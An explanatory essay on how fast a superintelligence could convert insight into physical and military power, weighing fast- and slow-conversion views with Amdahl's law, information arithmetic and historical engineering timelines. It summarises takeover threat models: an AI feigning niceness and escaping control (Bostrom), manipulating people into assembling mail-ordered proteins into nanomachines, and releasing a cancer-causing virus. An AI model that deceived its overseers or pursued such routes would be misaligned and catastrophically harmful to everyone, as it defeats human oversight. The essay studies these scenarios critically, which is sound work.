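# Whether superhuman intelligence converts quickly into physical and military power

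## The steps from an idea to physical and military power

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work, including science, engineering and strategy. Conversion is the process of turning what it knows into physical and military power, from working out how to build a weapon to having enough of them to defeat every army. People who study AI catastrophe disagree about how long this would take a superintelligence, with estimates ranging from days to decades.

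How fast AI improves is a separate question from how fast it can turn intelligence into physical and military power. An AI could go from ordinary to superhuman in a month and then spend ten years building something dangerous. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) distinguishes the two using a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. Cotra expects that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably need only a year or two to develop things like molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds objects, including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules exactly. Her forecast requires AI to improve very fast once it does all the research on AI, which Epoch AI found quite plausible. It also requires the technologies to be easy enough for such agents to develop in that time, and Epoch AI found almost nobody working on that question.

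### Sudden defeat and slow loss of control

In a fast-takeover account, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human interests) overpowers humanity suddenly, soon after it becomes able to. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a well-known version. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it needs to, and finally acts openly. If the AI can turn its intelligence into physical and military power within days, the secret stage can be short and leave little evidence, and people may see no clear sign of danger until they are defeated.

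In a gradual-failure account, humans lose control over years as AI systems take over more of the economy and government. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought this was more likely than a sudden takeover when he wrote *What failure looks like* in 2019. In the first half of his story, AI makes institutions better at hitting targets they can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and people slowly lose the ability to steer towards anything else. In the second half, AI systems that seek influence make themselves useful and look harmless until a shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover. Christiano wrote that the faster AI progresses, the more his expectations resemble the sudden takeover, because society would not have adopted AI widely beforehand.

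Slow conversion gives people time to notice that something is wrong, and it keeps the AI dependent on them. Cotra, debating the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, from miners to power-plant crews, to keep them running. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she pointed out that an AI that killed all these people before it could do their work would also destroy itself.

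Both of these are less reassuring than they sound. Christiano doubted that there would be a single point when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could rule the world while still needing humans for key physical tasks. That dependence may not last, either. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, she imagined a world in which AI and robots do every productive job better without human help. She expects that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and taking over would be trivial.

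Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is sufficient depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the winner may have to be safe from later attacks. An AI could therefore do enormous harm without achieving domination.

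### Design, testing, production, use

Four steps lie between an idea and a lead of that kind: design, testing, production in quantity, and use against opponents who respond.

Design is mostly reasoning, so faster reasoning shortens it directly. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can find and check a result without acting on the physical world. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (Nathan DeBardeleben, 2026) cites the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. An internal model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems, and the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

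Testing an idea takes both thought and waiting. A faster mind can choose the experiment and interpret the results sooner, but it still has to wait for cells to grow or for a specimen's turn at an accelerator. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, grants that capable AI agents would make it cheaper to choose and analyse experiments, but they cannot reason from a measurement that nobody has made.

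Waiting slows a project most when the work comes in serial rounds, which are experiments or building steps that cannot begin until the previous one has given its result. A hundred laboratories can run a hundred experiments at once, but if the third round depends on the second, the extra laboratories do not make it start sooner.

Mass production needs materials, energy, machines and labor. Better thinking can immediately improve a factory's layout or the instructions to its workers, but construction still takes time. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect that AI and capable robots would eventually produce an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories. Even they expect the start to be relatively gradual, because people would have to help build the first good robots. How fast robots could double their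 numbers after that is a separate dispute.

The last step involves other people, who have their own plans and armies. By August 1945 the United States had designed, tested and used an atomic bomb, and no other country had one. Participants in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, disagreed about whether this was a decisive strategic advantage. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that the United States was itself a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found it hard to take the same route.

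In the same discussion, Christiano said that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a team's assets than to be defeated by it, unless its abilities jumped quickly and took everyone by surprise. Years later, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to picturing the contest as one side against the rest. The Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires had help from local rebels, and an AI might likewise work through human factions, perhaps as strategic adviser to one side in a world war.

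So faster thought directly speeds up design, strategy, and the planning and analysis around each test. It speeds up the physical work of testing and production only indirectly, by reducing how much of that work is needed.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Engineers have a rule for jobs in which only some of the work gets faster. It takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, whose paper *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) dealt with the limits of adding processors to a computer. Let p be the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s the factor by which that share gets faster. Then

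overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the original time is 1, the unimproved part still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/s, so the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. In that case, the part that stays slow is the novel part of a task, which a human has to think through in sequence.

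If 10% of a ten-year project is physical waiting and an AI does everything else 10,000 times faster, then p is 0.9 and s is 10,000. The nine years of thinking shrink to about eight hours, but the year of waiting remains, so the project takes about a year and the overall speed-up is just under ten. An AI that thought infinitely fast would finish only about eight hours sooner.

The result changes if the waiting time also shrinks. In the table, the project's original length is fixed at ten years, and the amount of that time spent waiting varies.

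| Physical waiting | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest runs 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years and 18 days | 5 years and 4 hours |
| 1 year | 1 year and 33 days | 1 year and 8 hours |
| 5 weeks | 71 days | 35 days and 9 hours |
| 4 days | 40 days | 4 days and 9 hours |

In the top two rows, making thought another hundred times faster saves weeks on a project that takes years. In the bottom row, it cuts the project from 40 days to about four. Extremely fast thought therefore matters a great deal, but mostly after something else has removed the waiting.

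Amdahl's formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but the parties dispute whether it is. Suppose the year of waiting consists of twelve month-long rounds, one after another. A designer who gets it right after one round finishes in a month, and one who can trust a simulation might skip the rounds altogether. But an unfamiliar technology might need forty rounds, because nobody has the data to predict how it will fail.

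*Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading group's summaries, describes two of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence would think so fast that the outside world seemed very slow to it, and a quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Speed raises s. At 10,000 times human pace, a month-long experiment would last as long as eight centuries of human thinking. That time is wasted unless the AI can use it to make the next experiment more informative. A quality superintelligence might need fewer rounds of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant thinking to have a similar effect. If experiments are the bottleneck, they argue, it becomes worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research labour on designing and running the most useful ones.

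*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviews published cases and concludes that future AI might speed up cognitive tasks in biomedicine by as much as 100 times and physical tasks by as much as 25 times. With both speedups, the project in the ten-year example would take about seven weeks; with the cognitive speedup alone, it would take thirteen months. Both figures are upper bounds, and the study warns that irreducible biological constraints, among other things, may severely limit the gains. The eight senior researchers consulted for the study were sceptical that AI would greatly accelerate the design and running of experiments.

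Amdahl's formula also assumes a fixed amount of work. The computer scientist John Gustafson gave the standard reply in 1988, which is that people with more processors tend to take on more work in the same time. A superintelligence facing a year of unavoidable waiting could run a hundred projects side by side and finish the year with a hundred new technologies, though it would have none in the first week. It could also choose projects that involve little waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a related argument when they call a century of technological progress within a decade more likely than not. They point out that overall progress is an average across fields and that the slowest field does not hold back the rest.

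The average delay across fields matters less for takeover than for economic growth, because an AI trying to take over needs only one route that is sufficient to win. It doesn't need to speed up particle physics or clinical trials. The delay that matters is the one on the fastest sufficient route, including any delay its opponents can add by resisting.

### Three views

Cotra told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that people at one end of the debate expect a superintelligence to have extreme effects on the physical world almost immediately. Others expect the same technologies eventually, but only after intermediate stages. Cotra thinks AI that can sustain itself without humans is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. She said one of their disagreements was how quickly systems far smarter than top humans could discover radically new technology.

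On the fast-conversion view, a superintelligence could turn insight into decisive power within days to months, as in the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which proteins ordered by mail assemble into the first nanomachines. On the slow-conversion view, even a superintelligence would need years or decades to test, build and deploy its inventions. On the existing-means view, AI could gain decisive power without new inventions, through means such as existing weapons, hired people, computer intrusion and robots.

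## The case that a superintelligence needs few experiments

People who hold the fast-conversion view accept that even a superintelligence would have to learn from the physical world, but they think it could do so with far fewer experiments than human scientists would need. Yudkowsky made this argument in two short points near the top of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a California research group he helped found.

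Yudkowsky's first example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that surpassed everything humans knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He concludes that AI is not limited by human ability or human learning speed, and that a much smarter mind could learn from less evidence than people need.

Yudkowsky's second point is that a sufficiently capable AI with some moderate channel for affecting the world, such as an internet connection, would not find it difficult to build up overwhelming power that no longer depends on human infrastructure.

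AlphaZero supports only part of the first point. It shows that a program can learn without human teachers, but it learned from a lot of evidence, in the form of millions of games. It could play them in a day because the rules of Go determine exactly what happens after every move, so a computer can simulate the games. MIRI's *The Problem* uses a sister program, AlphaGo Zero, which also relied on a large number of practice games during its three days of training. Each game took very little time and computing power to run.

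### How much one observation can reveal

Yudkowsky also has a mathematical reason for thinking that a little evidence can go a long way. Suppose a scientist has a set of rival hypotheses and gives each a weight, its probability, so that the weights add up to one. She makes an observation with two possible results, yes or no. Hypotheses with a total weight of p predict yes, and the others predict no. A yes comes with probability p and rules out a weight of 1 − p. A no comes with probability 1 − p and rules out a weight of p. On average, then, the observation rules out

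p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Yudkowsky cites a limit that each bit, or yes-or-no answer, can eliminate at most half the probability spread across competing hypotheses. This limit holds on average. The average is highest, at one half, when the scientist considers yes and no equally likely. If the scientist was already 90% sure of a yes, the observation eliminates only 18% of the probability on average. A surprising answer can eliminate much more than half, but such answers are rare.

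An ideal observation rules out half of the remaining theories, so ten would cut a million equally likely theories to about a thousand, and twenty would leave one. If each observation ruled out only a quarter, it would take 49. Three hundred ideal observations would single out one theory from about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each ideal observation provides one bit of information, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky therefore grants that a mind's data limit what it can learn, but thinks the limit is far too high to reassure anyone.

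He dramatised this in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, and people realise they are receiving a binary message. After six weeks and about four million bits they have one picture, and nothing more comes for ten years. By then, two theories about the senders' universe remain. The second picture fits only one of them, the third forces a major revision, and by the fifth the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see. Humans eventually work out that their own universe is probably a simulation on the senders' computer, and that the senders are slow and not very bright. They get onto the senders' internet, solve the local equivalent of protein folding and trick someone into mixing vials that arrive by post. By the time the vials produce nanomachines, half a billion years have passed for the humans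 and three days for the senders.

The humans in the story represent the AI. In his commentary, Yudkowsky says that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam video of an apple would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity within three frames.

The argument succeeds against the assumption that data must run out at roughly the human level. It gives less support to the claim that a real superintelligence would need little data, because a limit on the best possible reasoner does not show that any actual reasoner comes close to it. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner has infinite computing power and checks every universe that a computer program could describe. He said he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no real mind will come anywhere near that efficiency. He also agreed that one result that seemed to favour him did not support his claim. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Minds that make optimal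 use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter pointed out that researchers had told a discovery program to look for conservation laws, in a situation chosen to suit that search. Yudkowsky agreed and called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

According to the story's commentary, repeated information counts only once, and a bit provides no information about something it isn't correlated with. Both conditions matter a great deal in a laboratory. An AI that has read the whole internet has an enormous number of bits, but if none of them depends on how a new molecule behaves in salt water, somebody has to test it.

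The mathematics also doesn't determine how long each bit takes to obtain. Suppose each yes-or-no answer about the million theories takes a week of laboratory work. A scientist who has to see each answer before choosing the next question needs twenty weeks. If she can choose all twenty questions at the start, for example by numbering the theories in binary and having each experiment reveal one digit, she can run the experiments side by side and learn the same amount in one week.

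The story's three-day timescale depends on an extreme difference in speed. Half a billion years pass for the humans during three days for the senders, so the humans think about sixty billion times faster. At 10,000 times human speed, the figure Yudkowsky now uses, an AI would get about 82 years of thought in three days.

### The nanotechnology scenario

Yudkowsky usually illustrates his second point with a real-world version of the story's ending. An AI with internet access orders proteins from companies that make them to specification. It then pays or persuades someone to combine them, without revealing its identity. The proteins assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds better machines. Those machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

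He calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well. He is not predicting that an AI would order proteins by mail, since something much smarter than he is would probably think of a better plan. Similarly, an amateur who finds a winning line in a chess position has shown that a grandmaster could win from there too, without knowing which moves the grandmaster would choose.

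But if one step in the nanotechnology scenario would take ten years of trial and error, the scenario puts no useful lower bound on how fast a superintelligence could win. Yudkowsky says he uses nanotechnology because people have analysed in some detail what it could physically do. He also says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, but that he has heard this less often since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.

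He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made a fuller case in the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* they point out that algae are already tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Many strains double their numbers in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two. Like all living cells, algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions. Proteins can in turn help make other materials, such as bone.

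Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could go well beyond this, because evolution is a poor designer. It can keep a change only if the change is useful, or at least harmless, at every step, so it rarely starts again from a better plan. In a giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the voice box still follows a route that made sense in fish, running down the neck and back up, a detour of about fifteen feet. Engineers could skip the useless intermediate stages. They might use ribosomes to make small tools, then use those to build machines from materials stronger than protein.

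This is good evidence that such machines are possible, and algae prove that at least one kind of self-copying factory is. Both are much weaker evidence that anyone could design a new kind with few tests, since living things evolved through billions of years of trial and error. Epoch AI responded similarly to arguments from fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. The flies prove that physical things can multiply that fast, but they are little evidence that an AI's machines would.

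Doubling times also leave out the time it takes to invent and build the first working copy. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that self-copying machines living on sunlight and air could consume all life on Earth in under three days. Yudkowsky and Soares think some of his assumptions make this estimate too short and others make it too long. They suggest the physical limit might be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely not three years. All of these figures start from a single finished replicator.

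### Ways to need fewer tests

Yudkowsky and Soares address that missing time most directly in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They concede, in line with Amdahl's formula, that faster thought would not necessarily speed up technology in proportion. But they argue that a clever mind would notice the delay and look for ways around it, and they describe several.

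The simplest way to need fewer experiments is to think harder about old data. A scientist may plan an experiment and then realise that earlier observations already contain the answer. As a modern comparison, proponents cite AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation.

If a superintelligence can't avoid a test, it may be able to use a faster one that is just as reliable, or run a quick, unreliable one many times at once. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, provided that their errors are independent. If all 25 use the same contaminated sample, they may all be wrong.

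A superintelligence could also test several questions in one experiment. Human scientists usually try to change one thing at a time, partly because tangled results are hard to interpret. A mind that thinks very fast could interpret such results quickly but would still have to wait for each experiment to run, so it would often choose to change several things at once. This could replace several rounds of experiments with one, as long as the later questions don't depend on the earlier answers.

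The AI could also build better equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single engineered bacterium that makes every drug on the AI's list, so that the AI wouldn't have to order each one separately from a laboratory. They also imagine bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that the AI could direct an experiment without waiting for people to walk between benches. This equipment could save a lot of time once it works, but somebody would first have to make it and find out why the early versions failed, which would itself take rounds of experiments done one after another.

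Finally, the AI could skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers did something like this with GPS satellites, by providing for clocks with and without Einstein's corrections. The method fails if all ten guesses are wrong, or if no single device can work in all ten cases.

Human engineers already adjust in this way when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares note that programmers release software that half works and fix it later, whereas the designers of a space probe spend years preparing it carefully and pack in as many instruments as they can. That is a fair point about cost, but the preparation takes humans years, and how much of that time an AI could save would depend heavily on how much of it is spent thinking.

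Their main example of people removing bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Someone who had the final equipment at the start might have needed only a few years. But the researchers did not start with it, and even with their ingenuity the project took thirteen years.

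General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a better example for their side. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists waited eight years for a test on new data, the 1919 solar eclipse, but that careful thinkers did not need to wait. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. The eight-year figure is a little misleading, because Einstein finished the theory in 1915, four years before the eclipse. His 1911 prediction of how much the sun would bend starlight was half the correct amount. If anything, this history makes the example stronger, since Einstein fixed his mistake by working on the theory, before any eclipse had tested it.

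Still, Einstein could work this way because astronomers had already spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit. An AI designing a machine that nobody has built may need measurements that do not exist.

A superintelligence would also have a lot of time to think while it waited for experimental results. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that AIs could think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. They assume that imitating one firing of a neuron takes a thousand transistor steps in sequence, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. Their estimate is about what is physically possible, and they do not derive it from the speed of any actual AI system.

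Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to avoid a great many experiments by doing so much thinking beforehand. It probably would avoid some. The number depends on how often designs fail for reasons the AI could have worked out in advance, which thinking speed alone doesn't determine.

### Many possible routes

Bostrom's version of the argument depends less on any one technology. *Superintelligence 8* lists six abilities, which he calls superpowers, that an AI could use to carry out his takeover scenario: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI that starts with some of them could use them to get the others, for instance by stealing money through hacking and spending it on research.

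Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. This makes the scenario more plausible but less informative, because the definition assumes the point in dispute. An AI with a superpower in technological research can by definition outdo all the world's laboratories, and sceptics doubt that an AI could do so quickly without laboratories of its own.

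The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to an earlier step in the argument, Bostrom's claim that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. His objection shows that more intelligence brings more power at some points and hardly any at others, but it does not show that Bostrom is wrong, because humans do have enormous power over mice.

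Bostrom thinks he can predict the outcome "without knowing anything about the detailed means that a superintelligence would adopt", as quoted in a reader's notes on his book, *Superintelligence* (2020). Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly about the far future in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* They find it hard to predict which technologies a superintelligence would invent, but easier to predict that its technology would end up close to the physical limits.

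Their book describes a takeover scenario that does not require molecular nanotechnology. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes it, the AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, and people then turn to the AI for cures. This is only one possible scenario, so showing that the virus would not work leaves the other routes open. In their view, the AI needs only one route to succeed, even if a thousand others fail.

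Some arithmetic shows when this is a good argument. Suppose there are ten routes to decisive power, each with a 10% chance of being fast. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one route is fast is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

A critic could therefore be 90% confident that each route fails and still be wrong that they all do. But the routes may share an obstacle. Suppose all ten depend on new biology or chemistry, and there is an even chance that all such work needs years of serial experiments. The probability that at least one route is fast then falls to about 33%. If the routes always succeed or fail together, it is 10%, the same as for a single route.

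An AI would need a wet lab to develop either a new virus or a nanomachine, so a long delay in wet labs would probably affect both. It wouldn't affect hacking or bribery, which need no new science. The many-routes argument is therefore strongest when the routes are of very different kinds.

### What the premises establish about time

Most of the premises so far concern what is physically possible: that a mind could extract far more from its data than humans do, that thought could run 10,000 times faster, and that machines too small to see could copy themselves and outperform living cells. Bostrom's central premise does too. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs it as the claim that an early superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. This leaves open how long an AI would take to use those means, which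 might be a week or twenty years.

All of these premises could be true whether conversion was slow or fast, so we can't use them to predict which to expect. If the first working nanomachine takes sixty serial rounds of experiments at two months each, it arrives after ten years. If it takes three rounds of a week each, it arrives after three weeks.

People have sometimes shown that a technology was possible decades before engineers could build it. Epoch AI notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Richard Feynman calculated in 1959 that a speck of dust could hold every book ever written. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures, a modern memory card still stores only about one fifty-seventh as much. They treat this as a success for Feynman's method, and it was a successful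 prediction of what engineers could eventually do. A superintelligence would surely have made the same progress faster. To estimate how much faster, we would need to know how much of those decades people spent thinking and how much they spent building things and watching them fail.

Fast conversion also requires that few rounds of experiments have to be done one after another, that each round is short, and that production is quick once a design works. The ways of avoiding experiments are relevant to the first two conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that each works "often" or "sometimes", but they don't estimate how often it would work for a new technology. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could figure out nanotechnology, because the problem seems to be mostly one of thinking and they don't expect the testing to take very long.

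A guess of this kind can be reasonable, but readers can easily overlook it beside the detailed physics. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar complaint, that people often discuss formal arguments that a terrible outcome is possible as if they had shown that it was likely. People can make the same mistake about speed.

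Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* contains a reason to be cautious about the guess. He writes that human science usually relies on unlimited retries, and that AI alignment is so dangerous because people must get it right on the first critical try. Yet he expects a superintelligence to build an unfamiliar technology with few retries. These views are consistent if the superintelligence is smart enough to foresee most of the failures that human engineers discover only by building. How many of those failures anyone could foresee, however long they thought, varies by technology.

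## The case that testing and building set the pace

Nobody has built a self-copying nanomachine from non-living parts, so there is no record of how such machines fail. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 LessWrong post, starts from this gap. It grants that a superintelligence could learn from much less data than people need, but argues that it would still need some. Someone would have to make the new molecules and measure how they behave, because even a superintelligence could not work out the answer from old papers.

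This agrees with Yudkowsky's own condition that evidence must be correlated with the question. The post compares the problem to particle physics. Physicists need accelerators to learn what happens at very high energies, and they can't learn it from random noise in their other measurements.

An AI designing nanobots would likewise need excellent laboratories to run precise experiments, build prototypes and record how each one failed in enough detail to improve the next. People run today's best laboratories, and the author thinks an AI's operators could delay nanobots by years if they wanted to, with a little cooperation from the rest of the world.

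Engineers sometimes build a complicated machine from a blueprint that works the first time. An experienced circuit board designer has a good chance of this because the chips behave very predictably within their specifications. Designers of nanomachines have no catalogue of such parts. They could try to calculate how each part would behave, but the author doubts that any computer could apply the laws of physics exactly to so large a system. Existing cells can copy themselves, but the AI would still have to make them communicate and run software, which would also take a lot of research. The AI couldn't easily hide this work inside harmless experiments, because experiments on something else wouldn't produce the data it needed.

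The author makes this claim only about nanobots, and accepts that a superintelligence might build them eventually. The author expected the argument to hold for at least several years from 2023, and to need revisiting once factories could make new machines without major retooling or robots could run laboratories unaided.

### Designs that tolerate ignorance

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same reasoning would have been wrong about protein folding. In 2008 even he had thought folding was the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and had argued only that an AI could solve special cases it chose because they were predictable. Then AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general.

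This is a good reason to distrust anyone's sense of what a superintelligence couldn't work out, but it is a weaker reply to the point about data. Yudkowsky himself describes AlphaFold 2 as finding deep patterns in an existing database of proteins, which experimenters had spent decades filling. There is no such database for machines that nobody has made. The post's author added that proteins are an unusually easy case, because they are all made of the same simple building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape is not the same as knowing what it does.

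Another commenter had a better answer, which was that a design can work even if its designer doesn't know everything about it. He quoted *Radical Abundance* by Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea of molecular nanotechnology. Drexler points out that people built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Aircraft wings stay on because engineers make them stronger than they should need to be. Taps work even though nobody can predict the swirls of water in a pipe.

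A nanomachine's designer could use the same methods. The commenter suggested choosing molecules with very predictable properties and including several versions of each mechanism, so that the machine would still work if most of them failed. The first device might even run experiments on itself and adjust, without sending results to the AI and waiting for instructions.

The post's author agreed that engineers do all this, but thought that finding a reliable design takes a lot of experimentation, certainly for a transistor if not for a pipe. Drexler's book offers some support for this. He says that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table, or clamp a sample in a machine and pull until it breaks. Safety margins depend on such measurements too. Doubling the thickness of a steel rod is enough if the estimate of its strength is 30% too high,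 but not if the estimate is five times too high, and a designer who has never tested the material may not know how large an error to allow for.

A third commenter noted that small errors accumulate quickly when everything has to work at once. Suppose a machine has 20 new parts, each with a 70% chance of working as designed. If the chances are independent, the whole machine works with probability

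0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008

or about one in 1,250. Now suppose the designer includes three different versions of each part and needs only one of them to work. Each part then works with probability 1 − 0.3^3 = 0.973, and the machine works with probability 0.973^20, or about 58%. Redundancy has turned a hopeless design into a reasonable bet. But if all three versions depend on the same mistaken belief about how the molecules stick together, they fail together and the improvement disappears.

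The same arithmetic applies to trying many designs at once. The post's author wrote that even 10,000 parallel attempts would not be enough. If a machine has 20 parts, each with a 70% chance of working, 10,000 independent designs would produce about eight working machines. With 100 such parts, the chance of getting even one working machine would be about three in a trillion. So the author's claim could hold for a machine with many unfamiliar parts but fail for a simple one.

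The commenter who quoted Drexler would not bet at even odds, in either direction, on whether a superintelligence could design working nanobots without experimenting first, though he leans towards thinking it could. Yudkowsky's lower bound needs more certainty than this, because a plan that works about half the time doesn't establish a minimum.

### How long new technologies have taken

Another way to estimate the delay is to look at how long people have taken to develop new technologies. Nikita Sokolsky, in *Contra EY* (2022), written a week after *AGI Ruin*, began with some of the fastest engineering projects in history. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War. Moderna had the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But these teams could build on decades of earlier work, and Sokolsky thinks that a designer of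 "diamondoid bacteria" would be more like the Wright brothers. (Yudkowsky used this name for his nanomachines, and probably invented it, according to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a later study of the idea.)

Technologies that had little earlier work to build on took much longer. By Sokolsky's count, 36 years passed between the first synthetic mRNA and the first mass-produced mRNA vaccine, and 40 between Einstein's theory of relativity and the atomic bomb. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and Sokolsky says mass production took another 23. He concludes that an AI, however intelligent it was, would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies. Until then, it would also need people to carry out its experiments.

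Some of these intervals are misleading. Factories built tens of thousands of aircraft during the First World War, within fifteen years of the Wrights' first flight. The 40 years before the atomic bomb include more than three decades in which nobody knew uranium atoms could split. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later.

One reader objected that Sokolsky's clock often runs while nobody is working on the problem. Early submarines had few backers, and other inventions had to wait for better materials. The reader suggested starting the clock when deliberate work began. He also noted that an AI would start with everything people have already learned. He could imagine an AI that appeared in 1760 needing 80 years to become established, but a modern one would not have to discover atoms first.

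Sokolsky also argues that research gets harder as it advances. He cites economists who found that research effort on computer chips had risen 18-fold since 1971, while chip density kept growing at about the same rate. An AI would also run out of easy discoveries. But this evidence can support the other side, since progress continued at about the same pace as companies hired more researchers. If researchers are what chip-making needs, millions of AI researchers could matter a great deal.

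A critic within the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI takeover, doubts that more researchers would help much. Scientists publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, but progress has not obviously accelerated. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that discoveries depend more on having the right ideas and instruments than on adding another clever person. The critic also cites the F-35 fighter, which took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and an American aircraft carrier that took about ten years to build and fit out.

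Numbers like these show how long large institutions take to build complicated weapons, but they do not separate physical work from budget disputes, changes of plan and time spent thinking. A reader who disagreed with the critic compared superintelligence to video game speedrunners, who follow the same rules as other players but waste far fewer moves. That reader expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take between a day and five years. The upper end of that range would be slow enough to satisfy many people who hold the slow-conversion view.

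Another of Sokolsky's readers agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but was unsure that it would be as slow as people are. The reader thought that having to work in secret might slow it considerably, but expected it to be much faster than human researchers if people cooperated. So the delay might depend partly on whether people knew what they were helping to build.

### Capability and power

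A working invention may still take a long time to change anything. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a technology from its application in useful products and its adoption by people and institutions, because each happens at its own speed. A review in Jotwell, an online legal journal, gives the example of one company inventing a better language model and another using it to make a legal research tool, which someone then has to persuade law firms to use. A faster inventor shortens the first step, but law firms may take as long as ever to change how they work.

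In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give some evidence that adoption is slow even when a product is easy to get. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users turned to them on any given day. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

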